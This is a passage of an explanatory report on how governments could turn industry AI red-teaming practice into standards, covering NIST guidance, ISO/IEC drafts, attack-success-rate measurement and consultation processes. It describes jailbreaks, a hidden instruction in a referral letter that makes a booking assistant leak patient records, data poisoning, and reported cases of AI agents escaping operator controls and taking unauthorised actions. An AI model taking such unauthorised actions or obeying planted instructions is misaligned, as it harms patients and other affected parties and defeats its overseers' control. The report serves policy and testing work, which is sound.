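# Developing government red-teaming standards from industry practice

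## What red teaming is and who writes security standards

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as an adversary to find flaws in a system. The practice began in the military and spread to computer security, and AI developers now use it on their models, usually before release. Governments would like these tests to follow a common standard. A company can currently say it red-teamed a model whether it hired specialists for weeks or ran an automated tool for an afternoon. As of December 2026, nobody has finished such a standard. In the United States, the work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes technical guidance and standards but does not regulate industry.

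### From war games to language models

In American war games of the early 1960s, the red team played the Soviet Union and the blue team played the United States. Because the red players had to beat the plan, they were more useful than colleagues who only reviewed it. Computer security specialists adopted the idea within a decade. The US Air Force had specialists try to break into its own shared computers. In 1974, two of these specialists, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described how they had got past the protections of Multics, one of the most carefully secured systems of its day. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA) broke into Defense Department networks with publicly available tools.

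Security professionals usually distinguish penetration tests from red-team exercises. Penetration testers try to find as many vulnerabilities as they can in a specified system. A red team pursues a goal, such as stealing a particular file, by whatever route works, often without the defenders knowing in advance. AI developers use the term "red teaming" for both.

An attack on a language model can be a piece of text, so the attacker may not need to break into a computer system. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) notes that such models often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it, a technique called jailbreaking. The same prompt can also fail once and succeed on the next try, so one failed attempt does not show that the model will keep refusing.

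President Biden put a definition of AI red-teaming into US policy in October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), usually cited by its number, 14110, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done in a controlled environment and with the developer. These flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and risks from misuse. The definition is much broader than the one used in computer security. It covers biologists testing whether a model will help with a pathogen, and students looking for biased answers about job applicants.

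### One exercise, from plan to report

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, describes most generative AI exercises as having four steps, starting with organising a group of critical thinkers. A small exercise in October 2024 illustrates one way to carry out the remaining steps. Humane Intelligence, which runs public tests of AI systems, held it with a US government partner at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security.

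According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the organisers had two objectives: to find the weaknesses of each model and of its provider's security, and to learn whether NIST AI 600-1, NIST's 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, was a useful framework for such a test. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several systems and found 139 new ways round their safeguards. It places the event in a NIST programme called ARIA.

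The participants then wrote a report on the vulnerabilities and how they had exploited them, but nobody published it. One of them confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), adding only that the time was January 2025 and that readers could draw their own conclusions. The Decoder attributes the lack of publication to political pressure, though the evidence for that motive is second-hand. The exercise had tested a piece of government guidance on real systems, but the people who write such guidance could not cite the result.

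### Five ways to write "test before release"

A lesson from an exercise like this can go into several kinds of document, which differ mainly in who must follow them. The wordings below are invented for comparison.

| Form | Who issues it | How "test before release" might read | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Nobody in particular; organisations copy one another | "We get people to attack each model before we ship it." | Nobody |
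| Guideline | An agency such as NIST | "Developers should have a red team attack the model's safeguards before deployment." | Nobody |
| Consensus standard | A committee of interested parties, under rules on openness, balance and appeal | "The organisation shall red-team the model before release and shall record the method and results." | Anyone who claims to meet it, or whose contract or national law names it |
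| Directive | An agency with power over other agencies | "Within 90 days, each agency shall stop using any model that has no red-team report." | Government agencies |
| Regulation | A legislature or regulator | "No provider shall place a model on the market without first red-teaming it." | Firms or members of the public within its scope |

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and an auditor can fail a company only for missing a requirement. A European Union "directive" is a law that member states must write into their national law. The EU's AI Act, a regulation already in force, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing.

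Guidance can also develop into industry standards or mandatory rules, and Biden planned for both in 2023. He wanted NIST's general guidelines on safe AI to promote "consensus industry standards". He also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to work NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. White House officials then had 240 days to start making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

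### The bodies and their powers

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and nearly all of its publications are voluntary for private companies. The Secretary of Commerce can make one family of NIST documents, the Federal Information Processing Standards, compulsory for federal agencies, but none of those standards covers AI red teaming.

NIST's centre for testing AI has had three names in three years. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promising in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That last change was only in wording. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the order on the White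 House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) page, which has agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers exactly the same technologies. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still write "AI".

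The 2025 change was more substantial. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing. The centre helps industry develop voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

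The centre cannot make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on agreements. A briefing by NIST (2026) describes memoranda with frontier laboratories that give the centre's staff privileged access to models before and after deployment, and that waive the terms of service so that staff may try to jailbreak the models. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* counts the centre among the technical offices that Congress never authorised by statute, so an administration can redirect it more or less at will, as happened in 2025. In February 2026, Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which has a subtitle on the centre. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors House legislation to put the centre into law, thinks it needs close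 to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Two other US agencies can give orders, though only within government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, issues binding operational directives to civilian federal agencies but mostly gives private companies advice. The NSA has comparable authority over national security systems, which are classified networks and those the military and intelligence services depend on. Biden excluded AI components of those systems from the red-teaming guidelines he asked NIST to write. According to NIST, the centre chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, in which CISA, the NSA, the Energy Department and others pool their expertise to test models for national-security risks.

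A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes international standards on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts, comment on drafts and vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) holds the US seat. The committee is drafting a specification on AI red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7. The committee's documents are binding only if a law or contract refers to them.

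In Europe, the AI Act is designed to refer to standards, which the European Commission asks two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the part of the Act it covers. A European standard can therefore have more legal effect than an American one with the same wording.

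Several governments also run AI safety institutes, including those of the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. The UK's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. These institutes test models and publish methods, but they have no power to give companies orders. They do some of this work jointly. For example, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists a preliminary assessment by the US and UK institutes of the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3.

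### What became of the American guidelines

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines enabling developers to conduct red-teaming tests. Carnegie Mellon's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* gives the deadline as 26 July 2024. The university had brought experts together that February to help NIST.

The same order required companies developing the most powerful models, initially those training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report to the government. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, companies reported any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, models' use of software or tools to affect real or virtual events, and models' ability to copy themselves. A company that had run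 no such tests had no red-team results to report.

In July 2024 NIST produced part of what Biden had asked for, a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). More than 70 experts commented, and a second draft followed on 15 January 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The document has seven objectives that together cover how to prevent the misuse of powerful models, and red teaming is one practice under the fourth.

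That practice, 4.2, is nonetheless the nearest thing to a US government guideline on how to red-team a model. NIST recommends giving the team a defined task and a measure of success, and choosing members for their expertise and their independence from the developer. The developer should compare the team's skill, time and resources with those of a real attacker and compensate for any shortfall, for example by giving the team deeper access to the model. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer should consider waiving its terms of service and legal liability. Afterwards, the developer should record the risks tested, the goal, the team's make-up, access and time, and a summary of how far the team got.

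This advice is sensible, but an auditor could check very little of it because Practice 4.2 doesn't specify a number of attempts, a minimum time or a result at which a developer should hold a model back. NIST also warned that its recommendations might not suit every case.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March, but no final version followed. The NIST briefing of March 2026 lists the centre's evaluation guidelines individually and does not mention AI 800-1. NIST did not publish a separate guideline on red teaming either. It could still have finished the text, because it had also based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force. The revocation therefore does not fully explain why no final version appeared, and a change of priorities seems the likelier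 reason.

The White House set out the new priorities in July 2025 in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan gave NIST and its centre many tasks, including publishing guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes, holding meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers share what they have learned about evaluation, and testing frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with the developers. The closest the plan comes to red teaming is a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities, among other things. The Wilson Center found that by late August 2026 the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54.

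Since then, NIST has written mostly about evaluation. AI 800-2, in draft in March 2026, covers automated evaluations, AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluation, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring after release. None of these replaces a guideline on red teaming, as work by NIST's own staff shows. They built an automated red-teaming system that uses an evolutionary method to search for attacks, keeping and varying what works, and concluded that security benchmarks often overstate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. The centre therefore does red teaming itself but has not published a guideline for others. In the same briefing, NIST promised guidelines on the security of AI agents and described an early "zero draft" on testing and evaluation that it plans to give to standards organisations.

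Two developments in 2026 bear more directly on red-teaming standards. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 provides for benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities, in consultation with NIST, and for a voluntary framework for developers. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices concerning AI agents that escape their operator's controls during training or testing. Under these practices, operators should red-team those controls, using both people and AI systems, before relying on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should use AI systems for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. Misuse of released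 models is a separate problem, and the fullest American text on it is still the unfinished draft of January 2025.

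## Deciding what the standard should cover

Every standard begins with a scope clause, which says what the standard applies to. This clause is hard to write for AI red teaming because developers use the term for several kinds of test. In February 2024, NIST was gathering advice for the guidelines President Biden had ordered. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described exercises that had little in common except the name and asked NIST to define and distinguish them.

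| Exercise | Who did the testing | Time and task |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, on GPT-4 and Bing | 20 in-house specialists, then more than 50 | An open-ended search for risks, then weekly sprints to find and rank them |
| OpenAI, on GPT-4 | 50 outside experts, paid about $100 an hour | 10 to 40 hours each, over several months |
| DEF CON, a hacker conference, on several developers' models | About 2,200 participants | 50 minutes for up to 21 tasks |
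| RAND, a research organisation, on two language models | 14 teams of three researchers | Planning a biological attack, with one of the models or with only the internet |

OpenAI's experts spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, and the DEF CON participants spent up to about 1,800. A report that gave only total hours could make the two exercises look alike, even though OpenAI's testers had months to return to an idea and the DEF CON participants had less than an hour.

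Suppose two companies each offer a hospital an assistant that books appointments. The first runs 5,000 automated prompts against the underlying language model and finds that 2% of them produce harmful medical advice. The second hires four people to attack the finished product for three weeks, and they find that a message hidden in a referral letter makes the assistant send out another patient's records. Both companies tell the hospital that they red-teamed the product. The hospital can't tell from that description that the first company never tested the software that handles its records.

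### The international draft

The ISO/IEC committee on AI is working on a scope that would cover both companies. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, the specification numbered 42119-7, is to apply to "all types of AI systems". Its planned contents are:

- definitions and terminology
- risks, objectives and attack vectors, which are the routes an attacker can take
- methods for planning and carrying out an assessment
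- procedures for documenting and reporting findings
- recommendations for fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle

The committee intends Part 7 to build on older work. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a series of standards for testing any software, with separate parts for concepts, processes, documentation and techniques for designing tests. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply that series to AI, using the risks of a particular system to choose the tests. Part 7 is to follow the 29119 processes "as appropriate", which leaves the drafters free to depart from them.

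The scope of Part 7 covers only "guidance", whereas the scope of Part 2 also includes requirements. If the final text of Part 7 keeps to its scope, it will mostly consist of recommendations, and a government that wanted a checkable rule would have to add the requirements itself.

The project is also at an early formal stage. ISO/IEC registered it on 15 April 2025 under stage code 20.00, which marks a new project. In late August 2026 the German standards body, DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, assigned to a group shared by the AI and software-engineering committees. Part 7 has not yet reached a vote on a final draft. National bodies held that vote for Part 2 between June and August 2025, and ISO/IEC published Part 2 that November.

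### Which profession to copy

ISO/IEC has shared the work with software engineers, and so has leaned towards the disputed view that red teaming belongs in software testing. Spring and Bawa argued for this view in *AI Red Teaming* in November 2024, when both worked at CISA. They treat red teaming as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the process of checking that a product works as specified and suits its purpose. They argue that AI evaluators should build on TEVV because AI systems are software, and engineers have used TEVV on software for more than four decades.

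Most of their article deals with reasons for thinking that AI is different. Other software can also put lives at risk. In 1986 a software flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Automatic brakes, like AI, must cope with situations their designers did not foresee, such as when a pedestrian steps out or the road is slick. Other software can be unpredictable too. Spring and Bawa note that in 2021 a tiny change to the data sent to NGINX, a popular web server, could give an attacker complete control of it.

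The comparison with NGINX is the weakest of these, because engineers can usually remove a flaw like that with a small change to the code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have worked for over a decade on images altered to fool image classifiers and have made little progress. Computer security has a few such problems too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Defenders deal with them by blocking particular attacks and adding more layers of protection. A red-teaming standard therefore needs a way to record the weaknesses that remain and the protections around them, since it can't assume, as an ordinary test plan might, that the developer will repair every flaw and test again.

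Spring and Bawa also define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation. Under that definition, Microsoft's in-house exercise would not count.

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, propose treating AI red teaming as part of computer-security red teaming. They rely partly on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported preparing for an engagement, scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since a company's team may agree terms with a client and never write about it. Still, the two sets of papers overlap little enough to suggest that the two groups have been working separately.

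Security teams could offer AI developers written rules of engagement, profiles of realistic attackers, and established procedures for telling everyone affected about a flaw. Such disclosure procedures would have helped in a case Sinha and colleagues describe, in which researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

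Opponents of this approach argue that AI and ordinary software are fundamentally different. They want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and they fear that security professionals would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or ordinary code. This reply is convincing when someone wants to steal the hospital's records, but less convincing when a patient asks an honest question and gets dangerous advice, because nobody is attacking anything.

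In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming began as a way to question plans and that AI developers have reduced it to looking for flaws in finished models. They propose red teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) supports part of this criticism, finding that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

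Majumdar and colleagues agree with CISA that red teaming belongs within TEVV, and they want AI teams to learn from computer security, though they concede that security methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically. Their history is sound, but their remedy would be hard to turn into a test standard. An assessor can check whether a team attacked the booking assistant much more easily than whether managers honestly questioned the need for it. The duty to question that need seems to fit better in a standard for managing AI projects.

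These proposals conflict less than their supporters suggest. A committee could take planning and record-keeping from software testing, and attacker profiles and rules of engagement from computer security. The 29119 series of software testing standards already provides for unscripted testing, so a red team could follow them without working through a fixed list of prompts.

### A model, a system or an agent

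In the hospital example, the model is the trained network that receives and produces text. The system is everything the hospital installs, including the vendor's instructions to the model, the filters on its answers and the connection to patient records. The system becomes an agent if the model can choose and carry out a series of actions, each depending on the result of the last, such as moving an appointment and then emailing the patient.

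Most red-teaming exercises test a single model in isolation, according to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. This is understandable because testers have limited time, and it is efficient because a developer can test a model once before hundreds of other companies build products on it. For some kinds of misuse, such as asking for help with a weapon, much of the danger comes from the information in the model itself.

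Testing only the model can still mislead a buyer, either by missing failures in the whole system or by flagging failures that the system would prevent. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Testers who attack only the model will miss failures that arise from the exchange. Sinha and colleagues add that individually safe components can be unsafe in combination, while good controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. For example, if the booking assistant can't open a record without the patient's password, a jailbroken model can't leak that record.

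Majumdar and colleagues recommend mapping how an agent interacts with people, other agents and its environment, because some vulnerabilities appear only in those interactions. Testing these interactions takes more work than sending prompts to a model, and testers need a setting where harmful actions do no real damage.

Even a thorough system test leaves out some real-world conditions. CSET notes that how much a language model helps a hacker depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model can't reproduce.

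ISO/IEC's choice to cover "AI systems" is sensible, since hospitals and agencies use systems. It would also include the specialised models that scientists use, which CSET says discussions of red teaming often leave out. But a standard that covered only complete systems would give a model developer nothing to follow before release. A better standard would allow all three kinds of test and require each company to state which one it carried out, and on which version.

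### Finding flaws or measuring them

The second company's testers found a way to leak a patient's records, which is useful to know even if nobody has measured how often the attack succeeds. Red teams have traditionally produced qualitative findings like this one, but developers increasingly want a number from them. That number is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a person or program judges successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rates often can't support the comparisons people make with them.

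They compare the problem to a medical trial. If researchers compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are at Microsoft Research, think that red teamers often make this sort of mistake. An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on three choices:

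- the criteria for a successful attack
- the range of harmful requests from which the testers draw
- the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information

Two rates are comparable only if comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense (conceptual coherence) and the rates accurately measure those probabilities (measurement validity).

The number of attempts allowed, for example, can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose an attack on the booking assistant works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^*k*, or about 64% for 50 attempts. One company could correctly report 2% and another 64% for the same assistant.

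Model settings also affect the result. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures. But the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied, so the average alone did not show how the model's behavior had changed.

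Judging whether an attack succeeded is a further source of error. Most studies count an attack as successful if the model complies with a harmful request, and they often use another program to judge this, which it sometimes does wrongly. Even a precise definition of success may not measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define failure as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it accurately without learning anything about safety.

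CSET describes red teaming as an attempt to measure security, but reports that current exercises on language models give no quantifiable results about risk. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that there are none. CSET would still like better measurement, for example by testing a model with and without its safeguards to see what they achieve.

RAND's exercise included a control group of teams that had only the internet. Eight specialists assessed every team's plan, so RAND could estimate what access to a language model added. Ee and colleagues recommended that NIST advise organisers to consider control groups, at least for the most serious kinds of misuse.

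*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes another aim, coverage, which means examining the whole range of harms a system could cause. Aiming for coverage helps keep a team from spending three weeks on one clever attack. But because nobody knows how many flaws a system contains, a team can't say what share of them it found, though it can list the kinds of harm it looked for.

ISO/IEC's proposed companion specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, usefully separates benchmarking from red teaming. Benchmarking scores a system against a target set in advance, while red teamers use their ingenuity to probe for weaknesses and adapt as they go. A standard could follow this division by making the search for flaws its core and measurement an optional addition, open only to companies that also disclose the criteria, requests and conditions behind their figures.

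### Security, harmful output and misuse

Spring and Bawa cite NIST's definitions of security and safety, which people often confuse. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to cause harm or damage. Safety means that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A leak of patient records is a security failure, while dangerous medical advice is a safety failure that can happen without an attacker.

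A standard limited to security would be easier to write because experienced testers already exist, and they usually have a clear test of success, such as whether they obtained a file they should not have. But it would leave out much of what governments worry about. Sinha and colleagues describe risks beyond the usual concerns of computer security, including harm to users' mental health and models that help people attack others. Biden's 2023 definition of red teaming also covered harmful outputs and misuse.

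Part 8 proposes nearly the opposite limit. It would confine red teaming to safety attacks made through prompts, on the ground that governments and industry mostly do it that way. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. Following existing practice makes a standard easier to adopt, but it also builds in the narrowness that Majumdar and colleagues criticise. A hospital that relied only on such a test would not learn whether someone had tampered with the assistant's training.

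### One standard or a common core

These risks also require different experts. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting psychologists or sociologists about harm to users, and chemists or virologists about weapons. They also suggest protecting testers from the effects of disturbing material, a precaution that a team attacking a login page doesn't need. A single set of detailed requirements would therefore be either not specific enough for the weapons test or needlessly burdensome for the login page test.

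The usual solution is a common core with profiles, which are sets of extra requirements for particular risks or products. ISO/IEC is moving in this direction with Part 7, which is general, and Part 8, which is meant to build on it for text-to-text systems. ISO/IEC lists both parts at stage 20.00, and Part 8 has a working group draft, so its drafters are building on an unfinished document. Part 8 also divides the field by technology rather than by risk. A profile for one risk, such as help with biological weapons, would let the drafters specify the necessary experts and a control group, and later revise those requirements without reopening the rest of the standard.

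With separate profiles, a company could choose the easiest one and advertise the result, which would be harder to do under a single standard. The core could reduce this problem by requiring every company to list the profiles it had not applied. In the hospital example, the first company would have to state that it had tested a model for harmful advice but had not tested the security of the finished system. The hospital could then ask for that test before signing a contract.

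## Gathering practice from developers, industry and agencies

Once a committee has settled the scope, it has to find out what testers do, what it costs them and which flaws they find. A few AI companies and security agencies hold most of that knowledge, and NIST can't order companies to share it. Instead, NIST asks for written comments, holds workshops, runs a consortium and signs testing agreements with developers. It can also learn from industry bodies and incident reports. The material made public through these channels so far is mostly opinion about good practice, with little evidence from particular tests.

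### Requests for information

In a request for information, an agency publishes questions in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and anyone may answer by a deadline. NIST (2023) published one on 21 December 2023, seven weeks after President Biden's order. According to a NIST bulletin, the topics included red teaming, the risks of generative AI, the labelling of synthetic content and global standards. NIST also asked what each practice cost and how easy it was to adopt, according to an extract that the American Economic Association posted. Replies were due by 2 February 2024, and NIST promised to publish them and use them in drafting guidance.

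Some replies came from organisations that mainly study testing. Ee and colleagues, for example, recommended giving outside testers enough access, independence, expertise and resources. A drafter could write that recommendation into a standard, but would still not know how much access had been enough in any actual test.

A second request, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), followed on 8 January 2026. It contained 24 questions, and people had 60 days to answer. NIST marked nine of the questions as priorities for anyone short of time, and invited concrete examples and case studies. The question closest to red teaming, 3(a), was about ways of finding and assessing vulnerabilities during development and how mature those methods are. NIST did not ask what a method costs or what it had failed to find.

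NIST also said it would post every relevant reply "without change or redaction" and told people to leave out confidential business information. A company could therefore offer a case study only if it was willing to let competitors and attackers read it.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, counted more than 500 submissions. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, put the number of substantive ones at over 80. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) is a careful three-page industry reply from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the largest AI developers. The Forum describes four kinds of risk, calls prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) an unsolved weakness, and asks NIST to develop repeatable ways of measuring resistance to it. The reply includes no test results from the Forum's members.

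That spring, NIST staff published their own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that existing security practices still matter but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of starting a new one. NIST can learn from findings like these which guidance companies would accept. The findings are much weaker evidence about which practices work, since many companies can recommend a method even if none of them has measured how well it works.

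### Workshops and the consortium

At a workshop, people can question each other's accounts, which they can't do with written submissions. At the February 2024 workshop at Carnegie Mellon, staff from Microsoft Research, the AI platform Hugging Face and the medical AI company Abridge discussed how industry does red teaming. But the published account attributes their practices only to "one panelist" or "another panelist". Someone drafting a standard would have to guess which organisation used which practice, and couldn't easily ask how well it had worked.

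Professor Hoda Heidari's group compared public reports of six industry red-teaming exercises. The teams ranged from subject specialists to language models that attacked other models. Some companies tested once, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Some published examples of what they had found, and others called their findings too sensitive to release. The reports often lacked details of how the developer had fixed the problems. Any standards body could repeat this review every year without the companies' permission, but it would cover only what they chose to publish.

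In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has published fuller accounts of red-team exercises on a deepfake detector, a language model and a piece of hardware. A committee can compare accounts like these, though three cases are too few to generalise from.

In-person workshops leave out people who can't spare the time or money to attend. The reserved hotel rate in Gaithersburg, Maryland, for NIST's May 2026 workshop was $276 a night. Online sessions are cheaper to attend. After a January 2026 workshop on its draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing the security risks of AI, NIST (2026) held virtual working sessions on the next version. Taking comments on a draft also helps because people can object to specific sentences.

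The NIST consortium offers longer contact. The Commerce Department announced it on 8 February 2024 with over 200 member organisations, including developers, universities and civil society groups. The department assigned the consortium's subcommittees to help with several guidelines, including the one on red teaming. The consortium now works partly through numbered task groups. Members can comment on a text before publication and keep working on a subject for months. Non-members can do neither, and there is no public file of comments like the one for a request for information.

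### From a workshop to ten practices

A document on AI incidents is the best recent example of these channels working together. The AI Action Plan told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in incident response standards. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026.

The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST took its working definition of the first category from a CISA playbook on sharing information about AI incidents. CISA had developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. SecurityWeek quotes nearly the same definition from an exercise that brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft office in Virginia. A smaller group had therefore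 already used a version of the definition before NIST put it to 400 people.

The agenda on NIST's event page listed speakers including some from Amazon Web Services, Google, the security company CrowdStrike and Japan's AI Safety Institute. NIST must have learned most from the speakers it had chosen, because other participants had only an hour of breakout sessions in which to describe their own experience. These sessions covered two topics in four groups, so if all 400 had joined, each group would have had about 100 people, with about half a minute each to speak.

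NIST's AI testing centre then wrote the document with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, they drew on existing guidance for handling security incidents and on the testing centre's experience running secure tests of frontier models. Members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, gave feedback. On 16 October 2026 the three agencies published their ten voluntary practices on agents that escape their operator's controls.

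That was five months after the workshop, whereas NIST's 2024 draft on misuse is still unfinished. The narrow subject and the Action Plan's backing probably helped. Public comments may also have had an influence. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in March that federal definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The October document contains a new definition for such cases.

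The process also had a gap in whose experience it drew on. MeriTalk describes Task Group 8 as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. These reviewers know the work, but they are also the main audience for the practices. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, makes this criticism. It says that four AI developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, that about half affected an outside party, and that none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga has a commercial interest in helping affected organisations, but those organisations do have information that developers lack, such as when they first noticed something wrong.

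NIST IR 8621, NIST's report on the workshop, records what participants asked for, including, according to ExecutiveGov, common formats for documenting incidents and contracts that give customers audit rights and access to evidence. MeriTalk says the report describes Task Group 8 as still to be convened and the document on agent incidents as still to come, so NIST seems to have written that part before the October practices were ready. A workshop report is more useful if it comes out before the draft and the drafters then say which suggestions they adopted. ISO/IEC committees similarly record a response to each comment on a draft.

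### Testing agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

Under a testing agreement, government staff can watch a test or run one themselves. The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

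Developers often give the centre versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, which lets evaluators find out what the model could do for an attacker who had already bypassed its refusals. They would have to test the protected version to find out how hard the refusals are to bypass. The 40 evaluations therefore can't be treated as 40 red-team exercises. NIST's announcement contains none of the results, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. The standards committee can learn from this work only if the centre turns it into general advice about methods, as it partly did in the October practices.

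The agreements also cover only five large developers. They would not cover the company that sold the hospital its booking assistant, even though that company decides which records the model can open.

Evaluators from other agencies can join these tests through the TRAINS taskforce, and they regularly give the centre feedback. This is probably the best way to collect what the NSA or the Energy Department knows, because their staff can discuss classified methods. But the taskforce deals only with national security and would learn little from an agency whose chatbot gives people wrong advice about their benefits. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that in March the centre also began working on evaluation with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. That work could bring in experience with more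 ordinary systems.

### Industry bodies and incident reports

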